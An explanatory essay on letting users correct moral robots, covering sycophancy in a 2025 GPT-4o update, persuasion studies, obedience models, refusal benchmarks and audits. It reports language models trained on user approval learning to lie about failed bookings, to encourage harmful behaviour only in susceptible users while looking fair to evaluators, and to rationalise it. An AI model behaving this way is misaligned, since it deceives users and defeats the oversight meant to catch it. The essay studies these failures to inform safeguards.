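|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Neutral chatbot (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

Both changes after persuasion were statistically significant, but those after talking to the neutral chatbot were not. Persuasion had a much weaker effect on how severely people wanted to punish the act. Overall, this effect was small just after the conversation and gone two weeks later, and arguing for leniency never significantly reduced the punishment people wanted.

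The design has a weakness, because the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people repeat them. The neutral ratings started near the middle on average, so they would drift less. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation. They also conclude that people were unaware of the influence, because people found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing. This is weak evidence, since someone can notice an attempt at persuasion without finding the speaker any less likeable.

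A robot that asks for corrections but defends its judgement whenever a user objects will sometimes persuade users to accept its errors, even though it has no instructions to persuade anyone. It would be safer for the robot to record the objection and ask what it got wrong, without arguing further.

### Robots that learn to please

A user who does speak up helps only if the robot learns the right lesson, and a robot trained to earn approval may learn the wrong one. Suppose 60 out of 100 users think plumbing is for men and 40 don't. Giving everyone the same fair advice would please only the 40, while working out what each user thinks and repeating it would please all 100. The robot's developers would then see disagreements fall from 60 to zero and might conclude that they had removed the bias.

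Something like this happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, pleasing users at the expense of giving them good answers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. It calls the ratings a likely contributor but hasn't isolated their effect.

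The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests before the launch, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and chose to launch based on the users' response. It finished releasing the update on a Friday, could see by Sunday that the behaviour was unacceptable, and began restoring the old version on Monday. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

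OpenAI changed several things at once, so simulations show the effect of approval alone more clearly. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had a language model talk to simulated users, who rated each conversation thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained the model towards the conversations that users liked and away from those they disliked, then repeated the process with the new version.

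In one task, the model had to book travel with a tool that always failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to rate the model lower for admitting it, so the model learned to tell them the booking had gone through. In another, users described temptations such as drug use, and the model learned to encourage them to give in when this earned approval.

In the second task, the researchers then had only 2% of users reward such encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from what it knew of their character and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. A moral robot trained this way might confirm a prejudice to the few users who hold it and sound fair to the rest, including anyone inspecting it. Asking the robot for its reasons might not help either, because when the model wrote out its reasoning, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for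 the user.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data had little effect, even when they made up as much as 75% of it. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data often helped, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of travelling, which is harder to detect.

The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad answers, so the experiment can't show how common such users are in real life. Liu and colleagues later found that real users tended to praise a chatbot for going along with inappropriate requests, which suggests that such users exist.

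Alfie's design is safer in this respect because a reviewer can still reject the answers it stores. The danger arises if developers make it their goal to raise the share of users who say "I agree". They should measure progress with questions that the robot's users don't grade.

### People who never hear the judgement

The careers robot at least talks to the person it treats unfairly, but often the user is someone else. Suppose a landlord asks a robot to rank five applicants for a flat, and it puts a Romani applicant last because of a stereotype. The landlord will probably get a good tenant anyway, and so has little reason to object. The applicant hears only that the flat is taken, so the one person with a strong reason to correct the robot never learns that it made a judgement.

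In the security task in Azeem and colleagues' audit, the patrol officer also learns that someone is "high risk" but that person does not. In the cadets' dilemma, the fate of millions of imaginary civilians depended on a conversation between a soldier and an adviser. A robot trained on the answers of people in the officer's or soldier's position will learn what they are willing to let happen to others.

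A fair-minded landlord might miss the bias as well. The five applicants also differ in income, references and how soon they can move in, so a single ranking can look reasonable. Someone would have to compare many rankings to find the pattern.

Asking more users won't help if all of them are landlords. The company could ask tenants too, particularly those from groups the robot has treated badly in tests. It could also require landlords to tell applicants that a robot ranked them and how to object. But an objection would often come too late to get the flat, and an applicant who can't see the other applications would find it hard to prove bias. The company could compare the applications itself, but only if it kept data on applicants' ethnicity, which many of them would understandably not want to give.

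### Harm that a correction can't undo

Users usually have some time to reconsider a robot's advice, but a robot may act before they can correct it. If a robot reads a private letter aloud, a correction can stop it from reading out the next one but can't make the listeners forget what they heard. In the *NormAct* simulations, planners without guidance almost never followed the norm against entering private rooms. A real user would probably discover such an error after the robot had entered.

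A robot can ask before it acts, but users tend to ignore constant questions, so it has to choose what to ask based on how bad a mistake would be as well as how likely it is. Suppose a household robot is 99% sure that the pills on the table are for the grandmother and 70% sure that she wants the radio on. If giving her the wrong pills is a thousand times as bad as playing unwanted music, the expected harm is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 for the pills and 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 for the radio. Uncertainty sampling, which selects the question the robot is least sure about, would have it ask about the radio even though the expected harm is greater for the pills.

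Even if the robot asks a well-chosen question, the user still has to notice the mistake. The grandmother may not realise that the pills are wrong, and she may well assume that the robot has checked them.

### What correction does well

These objections are strongest when correction is used as a barrier, which has to stop each harm before it happens. Correction is much better at finding faults. In the invented example, about 11 in 100 users give a right correction if it doesn't have to come before the harm. If 50 users meet the same fault and react independently, the chance that at least one gives a right correction is about 99.7%. Earlier users will already have had the bad advice, but the developers can protect later ones.

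The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that users respond independently. Like a majority vote, it fails if nearly everyone shares the prejudice, but it also fails if no user is in a position to see the fault. Somebody also has to read the replies, because the same 50 users would produce one or two wrong corrections along with five or six right ones.

Users' ratings probably helped to make OpenAI's GPT-4o sycophantic, but two days of public use also exposed the fault, which the company's tests had missed. The difference seems to be that the ratings were used as a reward in training, whereas staff interpreted the later feedback. OpenAI now accepts that its tests won't catch everything and that real use helps it find problems.

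Being able to contest a judgement also matters to the person being judged, however rare errors are. A young woman who thinks the careers robot has misjudged her won't get much comfort from its accuracy about everyone else. She needs someone to review her case and give her an answer, and a good correction system can start that process.

### Protection that doesn't depend on the user

Other safeguards can cover the steps where correction is weak, although each has a weakness of its own:

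| Added layer | What it contributes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Values that users can't revise | Users can't teach the robot a prejudice that the developers have ruled out | The developers may choose the wrong values |
| Refusal | The robot can stop before it does harm | It has to recognise the harm |
| Independent audits | Auditors can find patterns that no single user sees | They can miss behaviour that appears only with certain users |
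| Review before an update | Staff can reject bad corrections before they affect anyone | Staff may rely on misleading measures |

The case for fixed values depends on how far a robot should otherwise do what its user wants. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies this with a mathematical model of a robot and its owner. The owner knows how much she values each feature of an action, but sometimes gives an order that doesn't serve those values. The robot infers her values from her orders, and can then obey an order or do what it thinks she would prefer. The researchers prove that a robot that makes the best possible use of her orders does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. It does better if she makes mistakes, but only because it sometimes disobeys her.

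The proof assumes that the robot's model includes every feature the owner cares about. In simulations where the model lacked some of those features, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. When the model had extra, irrelevant features, the robot erred towards obedience but still did better than one that always obeyed.

A prejudiced robot may have this problem. If the careers robot's model has no feature for equal treatment, it may treat a user's instruction to recommend plumbing to a woman as a mistake and ignore it. Milli and colleagues suggest that a robot check for missing features by obeying its first few orders (ten in their simulation) and testing whether its model can account for each one on its own. If it often can't, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying.

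There is a good argument for letting corrections override what a robot has learned, since this protects users from the robot's mistakes. But the model behind the argument counts only the value to the owner, so obedience does nothing to protect other people from the owner. If a landlord who dislikes Romani people orders the robot to reject them, the order may express his preferences perfectly, and by this measure the robot should obey.

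Protecting them requires shared rules that users can't change, which would also stop malicious feedback from altering the judgements those rules cover. But if the developers get a rule wrong, users can't correct it. There should therefore be few fixed rules, and objections to a rule should go to someone with the authority to change it.

A robot also needs a way to refuse harmful requests. *When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025) presents the Empathic Ethical Disobedience benchmark, a simulation in which people give a robot commands that may be unsafe. The robot can obey, refuse in one of four styles, ask for clarification or suggest an alternative. A robot that always obeyed caused harm on 70% of the unsafe commands, and one that refused whenever the estimated risk passed a fixed threshold caused harm on 26%. Robots that learned by trial and error caused harm on between 1.3% and 1.9%.

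The lowest figure came from action masking, in which the software removes obedience from the robot's options when a command seems too risky. The rate of unsafe compliance with masking was still 1.3% under familiar conditions and 8.3% in stress tests with unfamiliar types of user, although Kuzmenko and Shvai write that masking eliminates it. Random errors in the robot's risk estimates probably explain some of the failures. In the stress tests, the masked robot also refused 31 times per session, compared with 28 for a robot trained without a mask.

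Robots should have options besides obeying and refusing, such as asking for clarification or suggesting an alternative. When the researchers removed those two options, the harm rate under familiar conditions rose from 1.7% to 5.0%.

A robot can also refuse a command without losing its users' trust. In a separate survey, 54 people, mostly young and living in Ukraine, read about robots that received clearly dangerous commands. They rated their trust at 2.8 out of 7 for a robot that obeyed and 6.2 for one that refused and offered a safer alternative. People might react differently if a robot refused because it disagreed with them about a moral question.

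The benchmark deals with accidents, such as a robot lifting a crate that is too heavy, and a robot can usually estimate weight without prejudice. Refusing to discriminate is harder, because the judgement that should trigger the refusal may have the same bias as the action. A robot that regards Romani applicants as risky could refuse to help them, yet agree to help a landlord reject them. The rule for refusing therefore has to come from outside the model it is supposed to check.

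Audits don't depend on anyone noticing a fault in conversation. Auditors can submit thousands of applications that differ only in ethnicity, much as Azeem and colleagues did with descriptions of people, and compare the results. But general tests aren't enough for a robot that learns from its users. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the model that misled 2% of its users scored about the same on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training. Auditors should therefore play many kinds of user, including openly prejudiced ones. They also need access to the conversations the robot learned from, which usually only the developer has.

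A review can catch many bad corrections before they take effect. The developer would apply a batch of corrections to a copy of the robot, ask both versions a fixed set of paired questions, and hold back the update if the gap between groups had grown. A review can still be overruled, as when OpenAI released its update even though its testers had sensed a problem. The company has since promised to block launches over concerns about a model's behaviour even when users seem to like the new version. The developers of a moral robot could adopt a stricter rule that user approval can never outweigh a failed test of equal treatment.

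Some bad updates will still reach users. Restoring the previous version of GPT-4o took about a day, which could be too long for a robot that enters rooms and hands out pills. A cautious developer would release each update first to robots that only give advice, and wait before letting it control anything that moves.
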